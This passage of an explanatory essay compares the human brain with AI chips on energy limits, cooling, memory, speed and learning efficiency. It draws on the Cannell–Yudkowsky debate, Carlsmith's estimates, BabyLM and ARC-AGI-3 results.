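The rest of the energy in Cannell's estimate goes to the work done at the synapse itself. He thinks a synapse, roughly like a connection in an artificial neural network, multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength, or weight. It does this in analogue form, so a physical quantity, such as the number of ions that cross a membrane, represents the result.

Analogue amounts are noisy. If about 100 ions should cross, the actual number will often be 90 or 110 by chance, and a count of N varies by about the square root of N. A device with 8 bits of precision must tell 256 levels apart, which takes about 256 × 256, or 65,000, charge carriers. Cannell's formula, which also allows for errors by individual carriers, gives about 100,000. At the lowest usable voltage, around 70 millivolts, one multiplication takes roughly 6,000 electronvolts. Multiplying this by 10^14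 to 10^15 synaptic operations a second gives his minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt.

The result depends heavily on the choice of 8 bits. Removing one bit cuts the number of carriers to a quarter, so a 5-bit synapse needs only about 1,000 carriers, and the minimum falls by a factor of 64. Cannell cites measurements that put the average precision of synapses in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, at around 5 bits. He chose 8 partly because artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn, and he argues that a minority of very precise synapses use most of the energy.

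The energy budgets are a reason to think Cannell's range for the minimum is too high. Levy and Calvert assign only 0.1 watts to computation in the whole human cortex. If they are right, the cortex already runs at the bottom of that range, which would be hard to explain if most synapses needed 8 bits. However, the cortex isn't the whole brain, and other budgets assign a much larger share to synaptic currents.

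Yudkowsky objected that the conclusion failed a basic sanity check. Each signal takes some 10,000 molecules of transmitter and thousands of ions, and he could not see how such a process could be anywhere near a thermodynamic limit. Cannell answered that the large numbers provide precision. By the square-root rule, 10,000 molecules can represent about 100 levels, or 6 to 7 bits. He added that a synapse also has to store its weight and update it as the brain learns. Yudkowsky replied that none of this showed that the 10,000-fold redundancy was necessary.

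Cannell explains well why an analogue synapse uses so many molecules, but Yudkowsky is right that a machine need not be analogue. DaemonicSigil calculated the energy a digital alternative would need. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and then discarding them erases 16 bits. At 0.02 electronvolts per bit, that takes 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure of 6,000. If the brain uses the noise in its synapses, a digital machine could add randomness with little energy. Taking a random bit from the surrounding heat even recovers some energy, because it is the reverse of erasing one.

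Cannell called the 0.32 electronvolts nonsense, because a working multiplier has thousands of parts that erase their intermediate results, with wires between them. He estimates that a digital circuit doing everything a synapse does would use at least 100,000 electronvolts, even with the smallest conceivable parts. The lower figure is possible only if the machine computes the answer without erasing anything on the way. So this disagreement, like the one about reliable bits, depends on whether reversible computing is allowed. If it isn't, Cannell has a plausible case that analogue computing uses less energy at low precision, though his estimate still depends on how much precision a synapse needs.

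A different objection is that even if all of Cannell's numbers are right about the energy needed to do what synapses do, the thinking that synapses support may need much less. One commenter compared the brain to a container of gas. Simulating the gas might take 10^15 FLOP/s, but that doesn't mean the gas is performing 10^15 useful calculations a second. The same commenter imagined an analysis of a single logic gate from the 1980s, which might show that the gate needed all the energy it used, even though engineers would still have done far better by redesigning the transistors.

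Cannell replied that we rate a GPU by the operations it can perform, even though most programs waste many of them. He said that how well the brain uses its synapses is a software question, which he had left out of this part of the argument. This is a fair defence of his measure, but it also implies that the measure can't give us the minimum energy required for a thought.

### Cooling and size

Cannell's estimate for wiring assumes a machine as large as the brain. A smaller machine would have shorter wires and could use less energy. He thinks the brain's synapses and wires would probably fit into a space with a tenth of the brain's radius, and a hundredth is the smallest he considers possible. He argues that the brain is this large partly because a smaller one would overheat.

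To illustrate this, he works out how hot the brain would get if it could lose heat only by radiation. With 10 watts leaving through 0.01 square metres of surface, it would come close to the boiling point of water. A brain with a tenth of the radius would have a hundredth of the surface. Because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, its absolute temperature would be about 3.2 times as high, around 1,180 kelvin. At a hundredth of the radius, it would be about 3,750 kelvin.

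A commenter called John objected that radiation is the wrong model, since blood cools the brain by direct contact, and air or liquid does the same for chips. He also thought Cannell had forgotten his own rule that shorter wires use less power. Suppose we halve the size of a machine whose power goes mostly into wiring:

- The power falls by half, because every wire is half as long.
- The surface falls to a quarter, so twice as much heat has to pass through each square centimetre.
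- The heat has half as far to travel to the coolant, so the same difference in temperature drives twice as much heat through each square centimetre.

The machine ends up no hotter than before. John was not very confident about the last of these effects. Without it, the temperature difference between the machine and its coolant would double each time the size halved. But he noted that the brain is at most about 2.5 °C warmer than the blood, and that liquid nitrogen would allow a difference about 100 times larger.

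Cannell said that he had meant radiation only as a starting point, and that his essay does mention active cooling. His more important reply was that synapses don't use less energy when they move closer together. If half the power goes to synapses, as he estimates, a brain a tenth as wide saves at most about half its energy and has to shed the rest through a hundredth of the surface. Cannell has the stronger argument here. He agreed, however, that the brain is far from the limits of cooling technology. An animal has little energy to spare for pumping coolant, whereas a data centre's operator can buy as much cooling as they are willing to pay for. Cooling may well help explain why the brain is not smaller, but it doesn't limit machines to a comparable degree.

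Cooling a computer doesn't get around the energy limit either. John calculated that cooling it to a tenth of its absolute temperature would cut the Landauer limit tenfold, but pumping the heat back up to the original temperature would take nine times that reduced energy, so the total would be the same.

### Machines that avoid erasing bits

Cannell and DaemonicSigil differ mainly in how they judge reversible and superconducting machines. When a commenter complained that "near thermodynamic limits" sounds much stronger than "near the limit unless someone makes reversible computing work", Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation", but denied that his argument against Yudkowsky needs a stronger claim. He compared himself to someone calculating whether a planned nuclear test will set the atmosphere on fire, who does not have to prove that no future technology could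 ever do so.

Cannell argues against reversible computers on the grounds that making them efficient also makes them larger, slower and more sensitive to noise. When an ordinary circuit overwrites a bit, it also removes any small error in that bit. A reversible circuit passes the error on to the next step, so errors build up until they are corrected, which requires erasing bits. Cannell cites a mathematical paper in which Siamak Taati shows that certain simple reversible computers quickly lose their information in the presence of noise. Cannell expects that a very efficient reversible machine would be larger than a brain and might only work well far from the sun. He also acknowledged that the feasibility of such machines was harder to analyse than that of conventional ones, and he does not attempt that analysis in his essay.

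Superconducting wires would avoid resistance without requiring reversible logic. DaemonicSigil saw no reason to dismiss them, since some materials already superconduct at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Cannell thinks that research on superconducting computers lost out to GPUs after receiving some funding for supercomputers, and that eliminating wire losses would help less than people expect. He told one commenter that wiring accounts for about 90% of the energy, so perfect wires would give at most a tenfold improvement. In his essay, however, wiring and synapses use about the same amount of energy, which would limit the improvement to twofold.

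Chips could also send signals by light. One commenter pointed to research at Berkeley suggesting that optical links on a chip could eventually send a bit for 1 femtojoule, about 6,000 electronvolts, more or less regardless of distance. By Cannell's rule, such a link would use less energy than an ordinary wire once the wire is longer than 6 to 60 micrometres. Cannell guessed that replacing all wires longer than 100 micrometres would halve the energy that chips lose in wiring. Byrnes, who disagreed with him about much else, also did not expect optical or superconducting links to cut the total by orders of magnitude.

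These are judgments about engineering, made in 2023, and none of them comes from thermodynamics. If we set them aside and calculate the least power for the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic operations a second, the answer depends mostly on what kind of machine we allow:

| Kind of machine | Least power | Brain's 10 watts as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell's wiring and 8-bit analogue synapses | 0.2 to 2 W | 5 to 50 |
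| Almost lossless wires, 8-bit analogue synapses | 0.1 to 1 W | 10 to 100 |
| Almost lossless wires, 5-bit analogue synapses | 0.0016 to 0.016 W | about 600 to 6,000 |
| Almost lossless wires, digital multiplication that erases only its inputs | 5 to 50 millionths of a watt | 200,000 to 2 million |

Yudkowsky's factor of half a million falls within the last row. Cannell did almost the same calculation and concluded that a millionfold improvement would be impossible without fully reversible computing. A factor of half a million therefore requires a kind of computer nobody in this debate claimed to know how to build at scale. The intermediate rows require less exotic technology and still put the brain well outside the range Cannell proposed.

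## How do AI chips compare with the brain in energy, speed and size?

The practical limits above describe machines that nobody has built. To compare the brain with chips already on sale, we need a common unit, and chip makers use FLOP/s. Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so researchers estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does.

### How many FLOP/s is a brain worth?

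The best-known estimate, which Cotra drew on, comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. The one he relies on most estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance. In the simplest version, if 10^14 synapses each receive one spike a second, and imitating the response to each spike takes 10 FLOP, then matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible.

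His "functional method" takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. He gave it less weight because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain, and because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex, the better candidate, is doing. The limit method, described earlier, gives only a loose upper bound. He only sketched the fourth method, which starts from how much information moves around the brain.

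He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. These are estimates of what would be enough, so a more efficient program might need far less. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low figures.

Cannell accepts the middle of this range but thinks it is far too wide. In *Brain Efficiency* he argues that we know the number of synapses well and their average rate of activity fairly well, at about one event every two seconds. If each event counts as one to ten low-precision operations, the brain performs somewhere around 10^14 to 10^15 a second. The weak part of this estimate is the assumed number of operations per event, and his later figures show how much it matters. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he put the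 brain at 10^14 synaptic operations a second, but equated them with perhaps 10^16 FLOP/s on a GPU. The GPU figure is higher because a synapse works only when a signal arrives, while a GPU usually multiplies by every connection at every step, even those with nothing to transmit.

Ma and Guo's 2025 figure of 6 × 10^18 is well above Carlsmith's range, but it depends on their unconfirmed theory of how neurons store information. So 10^15 is a reasonable central value, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

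### Operations per joule

A brain worth 10^15 FLOP/s that runs on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. For the chip, we can take the Rubin GPU, the current AI processor from NVIDIA. The company says that a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 of them, which comes to 2,500 watts each, including each chip's share of the site's other equipment. How much arithmetic a Rubin does depends on the numerical precision, meaning the number of bits in each number:

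| Precision | FLOP/s per GPU | FLOP/J | Brain's advantage at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 3.5 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 3.6 times |
| 8 bits | 1.75 × 10^16 | 7 × 10^12 | 7 times |
| 16 bits | 4 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 31 times |

Since synapses seem to have about 5 bits of precision, the first two rows give the fairest comparison. The gap has shrunk since 2022, when Cannell estimated that the brain used 30 times less energy than a GPU of similar throughput. It is now much smaller than the uncertainty about how much computation the brain does. If the brain does the equivalent of less than 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is well within Carlsmith's range, a Rubin site already does more arithmetic per joule.

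The energy comparison depends on which watts we count. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists an earlier chip that draws 1,200 watts by itself and 1,900 watts with its share of the surrounding equipment. At 4 bits, that gives 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/J for the chip alone and 7 × 10^12 FLOP/J with the equipment. The brain's 20 watts similarly leave out the heart, lungs and gut that keep it supplied. The chip figures are all peak rates, and real programs seldom keep all of a chip's arithmetic units busy.

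### Memory

Cannell thinks chips lag the brain most in memory, and Carlsmith warned that a processor's capacity for arithmetic is useless if the data can't reach it in time. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic strengths. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

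Cannell's own estimate of the brain's storage is much lower, at about 10 terabytes. But in an earlier essay he counted 2 × 10^14 synapses with 5 bits each, which is 125 terabytes. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 35 of them to hold 10 terabytes and more than 430 to hold 125. In 2022, Cannell thought one GPU could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed.

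Moving the data is harder than storing it. A synapse stores and uses its weight in the same place, but a GPU has to fetch most of its weights from separate memory chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that fetching one bit from such memory takes about 5 picojoules (5 × 10^-12 joules). Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, while one operation on it takes about 0.15.

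Fetching every weight once in a network with 10^15 bits of weights would use 5,000 joules. Cannell calculated nearly 3,000 joules from his disputed rule for wires, so this part of his argument doesn't depend on the rule. At 100 passes a second, the fetching alone would take 300 to 500 kilowatts. The brain sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, and Cannell estimates that there are about 10,000 times fewer of those than weights.

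Data centres reduce this waste by running many copies of a network together, so that the chip reads each weight once for all of them. A Rubin reads 19.2 terabytes a second and can perform about 1,800 4-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A byte holds two 4-bit weights, and each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so a single copy uses only 4 of those 1,800 operations. Keeping the chip busy therefore takes about 450 copies working in step. The near-parity in the table above applies to a data centre with hundreds of jobs for the same model, and a single artificial brain on the same hardware would do far worse.

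### How much better conventional chips can get

Ho and colleagues, then at the research institute Epoch AI, estimated a practical limit for CMOS, the technology in nearly all processors today. They added the energy used to switch transistors to the energy used to charge wires.

For the transistors, they started from the Landauer limit and allowed another factor of ten to a hundred for reliability. A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch during any one operation, so each operation takes at least about 30 switches. Control circuits could raise this to 3,000. For the wires, they used the same capacitor formula as Byrnes. They assumed the voltage could fall from today's 0.7 volts to between 0.6 and 0.1. Capacitance per centimetre has barely changed in 15 years, but they allowed for it to fall by up to a factor of ten.

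Then they drew random values from all these ranges many times. The central result was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J at 4 bits, and typical draws were within a factor of five of it. Ho and colleagues summarize this as room for a further 50- to 1,000-fold improvement, with a middle value of about 200.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) cites the 200-fold figure and puts the efficiency of today's chips at about 10^13 FLOP/J. A 200-fold gain would raise that to 2 × 10^15 FLOP/J, enough for a 20-watt machine to perform 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Conventional chips would therefore eventually surpass the brain's energy efficiency if the brain does the equivalent of less than 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, but not if it does more.

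The 200 doesn't quite fit that starting point, though. Epoch's researchers counted it from the 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J of NVIDIA's older H100 chip at 16 bits. On 4-bit numbers, their limit is about 340 times the figure for a Rubin site, and the break-even point rises to 9.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s:

| Brain worth | Brain's FLOP/J | Compared with Rubin at 4 bits | Compared with the CMOS limit |
|---|---|---|---|
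| 10^13 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^11 | 28 times worse | 9,400 times worse |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^13 | 3.6 times better | 94 times worse |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^14 | 36 times better | 9 times worse |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^15 | 360 times better | about equal |

For nearly all of Carlsmith's range, ordinary chips could eventually do more arithmetic per joule than the brain. At his central value, they could do about a hundred times more, far short of Yudkowsky's half a million.

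A 340-fold gain would also take about 17 years at the trend Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, a doubling every two years. Recent progress at a fixed precision looks slower. The B300 chip does 1.9 × 10^12 FLOP/J at 16 bits, counting only the chip's own power, which is about a third more than the H100. Much of the recent improvement has come from using shorter numbers, and 4-bit numbers can't get much shorter. In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023), engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, also describe conventional CMOS as "fast approaching practical limits" and look to reversible circuits for further gains.

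Forethought also gives a much higher maximum of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, based on the Landauer limit of about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule and an assumed 10 erasures per 8-bit operation. This is about six and a half orders of magnitude above today's chips. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it is also 600,000 times the brain's efficiency, which is close to Yudkowsky's figure.

Forethought presents this as the limit for computers that are not reversible, but ordinary logic is unlikely to reach it. Counting ten erasures leaves out nearly all of a multiplier's intermediate results, which was also Cannell's objection to DaemonicSigil's figure. Even Ho and colleagues' most favourable assumptions for transistors, with no energy spent on wires, give only about 10^18 FLOP/J at 4 bits. Shankar (2023) estimates that microelectronic systems could improve by a factor of up to 100 million, which would exceed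 even Forethought's limit if measured from an H100.

### Chips that work like brains

Epoch's limit excludes analogue chips and chips that compute inside their memory, and a brain-like chip may be both. The usual design is a crossbar, in which input wires cross output wires at right angles, with an adjustable resistor at each crossing. Each resistor's setting is a weight. When a voltage arrives on an input wire, the current through each resistor is the voltage multiplied by that resistor's weight, and the currents add up along the output wire. The chip does all these multiplications in one step, without fetching any weights from memory.

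Cannell compared published figures for such analogue accelerators with his estimate for the brain. The best accelerators were about as efficient as the brain, but only at less than 4 bits of precision. The figures include both existing and predicted devices, so they are weak evidence about what a complete brain-like computer would achieve.

His theory does explain why low precision suits these chips. The 6,000 electronvolts he allows for an 8-bit analogue multiplication correspond to about 10^15 operations per joule. Epoch's limit for digital chips, scaled to 8 bits, is 1.2 × 10^15, so analogue has no advantage at that precision. At 4 bits the analogue energy falls 256-fold and the digital energy only fourfold, which makes analogue about 60 times more efficient, not counting the energy used by its wires. Copying the brain could therefore save much more energy in chips that can work with low-precision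 weights.

### Does a faster clock mean faster thought?

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second and chips run at around a billion cycles a second, the millionfold difference in speed that Yudkowsky cited in 2008. He later argued that some thinking also takes fewer resources at this higher speed. A fast serial machine can do the work of many slow parallel ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the slow ones can't match its speed on a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last.

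Looking up a name in a sorted list of a million shows how this can save work. A serial machine checks the middle name, discards half the list and repeats, so it finishes in about 20 comparisons. A parallel machine that has time for only one step must make all million comparisons at once. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that a skilled builder could achieve general intelligence with less computation in the same way.

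Cannell replies that physics favours parallel machines. A purely serial processor carries out one instruction per cycle, which leaves nearly all of a modern chip's 100 billion transistors idle. It also has to wait for data, since even light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross a computer 10 centimetres wide. This limits a program that jumps around in memory to a few billion steps a second. By Cannell's estimate, the best possible parallel machine of that size could do about 10^16 times as much. He adds that people can recognize an image in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps of 10 milliseconds each. He takes this as a sign that the brain already uses close to the fewest steps possible.

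Yudkowsky is right that some tasks have efficient serial solutions, and Cannell concedes that the brain is probably inefficient at some of them, such as multiplying large numbers. But Yudkowsky gives no reason to think that general intelligence consists mostly of such tasks. The success of neural networks on GPUs is evidence against him, since each pass through a network consists of a modest number of very wide parallel steps. This evidence isn't conclusive, because language models also rely on long serial computations. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the one before it, so a thousand-token answer takes a thousand passes, one after another. A model can also write an ordinary program and leave the serial work to a processor.

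Cannell also claims that a brain-sized network gains little speed from a fast clock, because it spends so much of its time moving weights. The Rubin's specifications support this claim. The chip takes 15 milliseconds to read its entire memory, so if a network's weights fill that memory and every pass uses all of them, the chip can make at most 67 passes a second at any clock speed. The brain takes about 100 steps a second, at 10 milliseconds each.

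One way around this is to spread the same network over more chips. Each chip then has less to read, so a pass takes less time, until sending results between the chips becomes the bottleneck. Another is to use faster memory. Hashrate Index lists a specialized chip, the Groq 3, that reads 80 terabytes a second but holds only about 500 megabytes. It could read its whole memory 160,000 times a second, but holding a 10-terabyte brain would take 20,000 of these chips. Cannell had described this trade-off between a large slow memory and a small fast one.

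Actual output speeds fall between the two views. Cannell estimates that people take in about five words a second, and ordinary speech is about half as fast. Commercial chatbots commonly write about 100 tokens, or 75 words, a second, which is roughly 15 times faster than people read and 30 times faster than they talk. So although the chips' clock is a million times faster than the brain's, the speedup in a single conversation is only in the tens. Even this comparison favors the machine, because a model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up half a terabyte, a twentieth of Cannell's lower figure for the brain. Models read far faster than they write because they can process all the words of a document in parallel.

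Machines could still run faster than the brain. Cannell calculates that a machine as energy-efficient as the brain, which uses 10 watts at 1,000 steps a second, would need 10 kilowatts at a million steps a second and 10 megawatts at a billion. He concludes that the brain is slow because it has so little energy, and points out that 10 megawatts in the volume of a skull would make it hotter than the sun's surface. But a data centre can spread that power over a much larger volume, and NVIDIA's specification is for a site with ten times as much power. The obstacle to a brain a million times faster is that nobody has built the hardware, which would have to store its weights where it uses them, as the brain does.

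### Size and copying

A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and its brain has to be fed and cooled for life. The human brain is already about three times as large as we would expect for a primate of our build, and its tissue uses ten times as much power as the same amount of other body tissue. Size alone doesn't explain intelligence, though. By Cannell's figures, the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, compared with about 20 billion in people.

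A data centre can grow as long as its owner can get chips and electricity. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. It thinks this share could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could multiply the total electricity supply about 3,000 times. Together these would allow about five orders of magnitude more computing without better chips, though only after a vast amount of construction.

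At 4 bits, the GPUs at the 100-megawatt site perform 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, enough arithmetic for 1.4 million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Their memory is about 12,000 terabytes, which holds the weights of only 1,200 different brains at Cannell's lower figure for memory per brain, or about 100 at his higher one. The site could therefore run about a thousand copies of each of 1,200 minds, if we ignore the working memory that each copy also needs. This is close to Cannell's 2022 prediction that anyone who could run one brain-sized network on GPUs would be able to run about a thousand copies of it.

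A person needs decades to become an expert and can pass that expertise on only through language and example, at a few words a second. The network connection of a single Rubin GPU could transfer a 10-terabyte model in less than a minute, and the copy would contain everything the original had learned. But even a thousand copies would each have the same size and the same gaps in knowledge as the original, so getting a larger mind requires training a larger network.

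## How much more data and practice does AI need than a person?

Training a larger network takes data as well as computing power, and the amount of data AI needs is the usual evidence that people learn better than machines. The comparison is harder than it looks, because learning efficiency can refer to any of these:

- the data a learner needs, such as words heard or games played
- the computation it performs while learning from that data
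- the number of steps it takes, once trained, to learn a task it has never met.

A learner can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a chess player who studies each game for a week may need few games but a lot of thought.

### Words

In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) take 100 million words as typical of what people hear while acquiring language. Cannell's figure in *Brain Efficiency* is a hundred times higher, but it covers 64 years at five words a second, including time asleep.

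According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), developers typically train large language models on trillions of words. Few still publish exact amounts, but Meta did for Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. Meta trained the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words.

| Learner | Words | Multiple of 100 million |
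|---|---|---|
| Person acquiring language | 100 million | 1 |
| Person aged 64, by Cannell's count | 10 billion | 100 |
| GPT-3 (2020), by Cannell's count | 100 billion | 1,000 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 11 trillion | 110,000 |

People also learn from what they see. Cannell estimates that the eyes supply about 100,000 bits, after compression, every fifth of a second, or 10^15 bits in a lifetime. At his rate of 10 bits a word, Llama's training text contains only about 10^14 bits. He thinks this helps explain the gap, since a language model has to learn what words mean without having seen or touched the things they refer to. But people born blind learn to speak fluently, so most of those bits can't be essential for language.

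### Models trained on a child's share of text

In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers try to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The organizers offer text that includes 29 million words of speech to children, along with children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. In 2025 the organizers limited training to about ten passes through the text, because no child hears the same sentences hundreds of times.

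One test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in a point of grammar, and the model must assign the correct one a higher probability. Another, GLUE, covers reading tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the models get some extra training for each task. In 2025, some BabyLM models did about as well on grammar as a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. On GLUE they all scored below both Llama and people. Charpentier and colleagues also cite Askari and colleagues, who found that models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation.

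Progress has been slow. In the 100-million-word category, the best new entry of 2025 averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. In the 10-million-word category, the best entry beat GPT-BERT by one point.

BabyLM also partly tests Cannell's explanation that language models learn slowly because they never see what words refer to. If he is right, training on pictures as well as text should help. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no entry trained on both had beaten the organizers' baselines. Models that learned by interacting with a larger model had not beaten those that learned from text alone, either. The picture result is weak evidence against Cannell, because the organizers supplied the images in a processed form that may have held the models back.

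More seriously, these models are poor at learning new tasks. A large language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, but it develops the circuits it needs for this only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. BabyLM models are trained on fewer tokens than that, even counting repeats, and the organizers found that the models could not learn reliably from prompts.

Network size may explain part of the gap, because larger networks generally learn more from each example. GPT-BERT has about 120 million parameters, while Cannell counts 2 × 10^14 synapses in the brain.

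### Photographs and board games

AI caught up with people at learning to classify photographs some time ago. ImageNet is a standard test in which a system sorts pictures into about a thousand categories, some as obscure as particular kinds of mushroom. According to *Brain Efficiency*, by 2021 a network that had first trained on unlabelled pictures needed about 100 labelled examples per category to match a trained person. A person would take about 40 hours to look at that many pictures once. The network had an advantage over the brain because it applied the same weights to every part of a picture, so what it learned about one part applied to the rest. But people have the advantage of having seen about a billion images by the age of 32, by Cannell's count, which is roughly a thousand times as many as ImageNet contains.

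Cannell also claimed parity between AI and people in the board game Go, but his own figures don't support it. He estimated that a professional plays 40,000 games in ten years of training and that DeepMind's AlphaGo needed about 400,000 to reach champion level. He calculated that its successor AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself, needed 4 million positions, or 40,000 games. But he based this on 100,000 rounds of training with 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million positions. At the same 100 positions per game, that is 4 million games, a hundred times as many as the professional plays.

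EfficientZero, a 2021 system from Tsinghua University and the University of California, Berkeley, is a better example. It learned to play Atari video games at a human level from two hours of play. But it also evaluated a huge number of imagined positions, about as many as similar systems without this kind of planning evaluate in total. Cannell concluded that AI had matched people in how much it learns from each real move, but that the brain still learns much more from each imagined one. If a machine ran a million times faster than the brain and learned as much at every step, it would get through ten years of practice in about five minutes, compared with the roughly 30 hours AlphaZero took.

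### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation has built a more direct test of how quickly a trained system learns something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation's baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. If the baseline is h actions and an AI takes a actions, the AI scores (h/a)² for the level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. Thinking between actions doesn't affect the score.

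Most people would score below 100%. The foundation accepted a game if at least two of the ten testers finished it, and the baseline for each level includes only the people who completed that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

AI scores on the test rose very fast in 2026. The best model scored 0.5% when the test launched in March, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) warns against comparing scores from before and after 14 April, when the foundation changed its baseline from the second-best person to the median. That change made the test easier, but not by nearly enough to explain the rise.

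The result also depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores with two harnesses. Astra's 62.7% comes from the standard one, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with the other, which keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. In a run at its highest reasoning setting, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

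OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept its reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it. Without that reasoning, the model had to work out the game again at every turn. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly. That is a good reason to use the standard harness to compare companies, but the harness that keeps a model's reasoning gives a fairer comparison with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

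Some harnesses help much more than that. With one called Duke, the older model Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says a harness from NVIDIA took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. However, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists NVIDIA's system among those tested on the public games, and the 30.2% came from the private games, which are harder.

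Developers can also train a model on large numbers of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but doesn't prevent it.

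Even so, Astra's result is strong evidence that AI can now learn some new tasks from as little experience as people need. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Astra had also been trained extensively before it played them, so its efficiency in a new game is little evidence of how efficiently it acquired its general abilities.

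### Training computation

Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, which is what a brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s would do in about 30 years. Training a language model takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 36 times the estimate for a human lifetime, a much smaller gap than the one in the number of words each learns from.

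Training an AI might not take more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime. If the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, Llama's training used as much computation as a brain performs in 3,600 lifetimes. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the range, it used about a third of a lifetime's computation.

The strongest models of 2026 have probably used more computation than Llama. In February 2025, Forethought projected that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP, or 100,000 lifetimes, assuming the same proportional increase from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That projection was probably too high, because the 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs would need four and a half years to perform that many operations, even at its peak 8-bit rate.

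The gap in computation is smaller than the gap in words because the brain does far more computation per word. If it performs 10^15 FLOP/s and takes in five words a second, it uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP per word, about 60 times as many as Llama used per word in training. Much of that computation is for things other than language, but people may well learn more from each word partly because they process it more thoroughly.

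If so, developers could make up for a shortage of data by using more computation. The evidence from BabyLM is mixed. In 2024, models improved when developers trained them on the same text more times. In 2025, when repetition was limited, the text-only models that used more computation did not do clearly better.

### What evolution supplied

These comparisons start at birth. A common objection is that they should start much earlier, because evolution did much of the brain's training over hundreds of millions of years. A language model starts from random weights and has to learn everything from its data.

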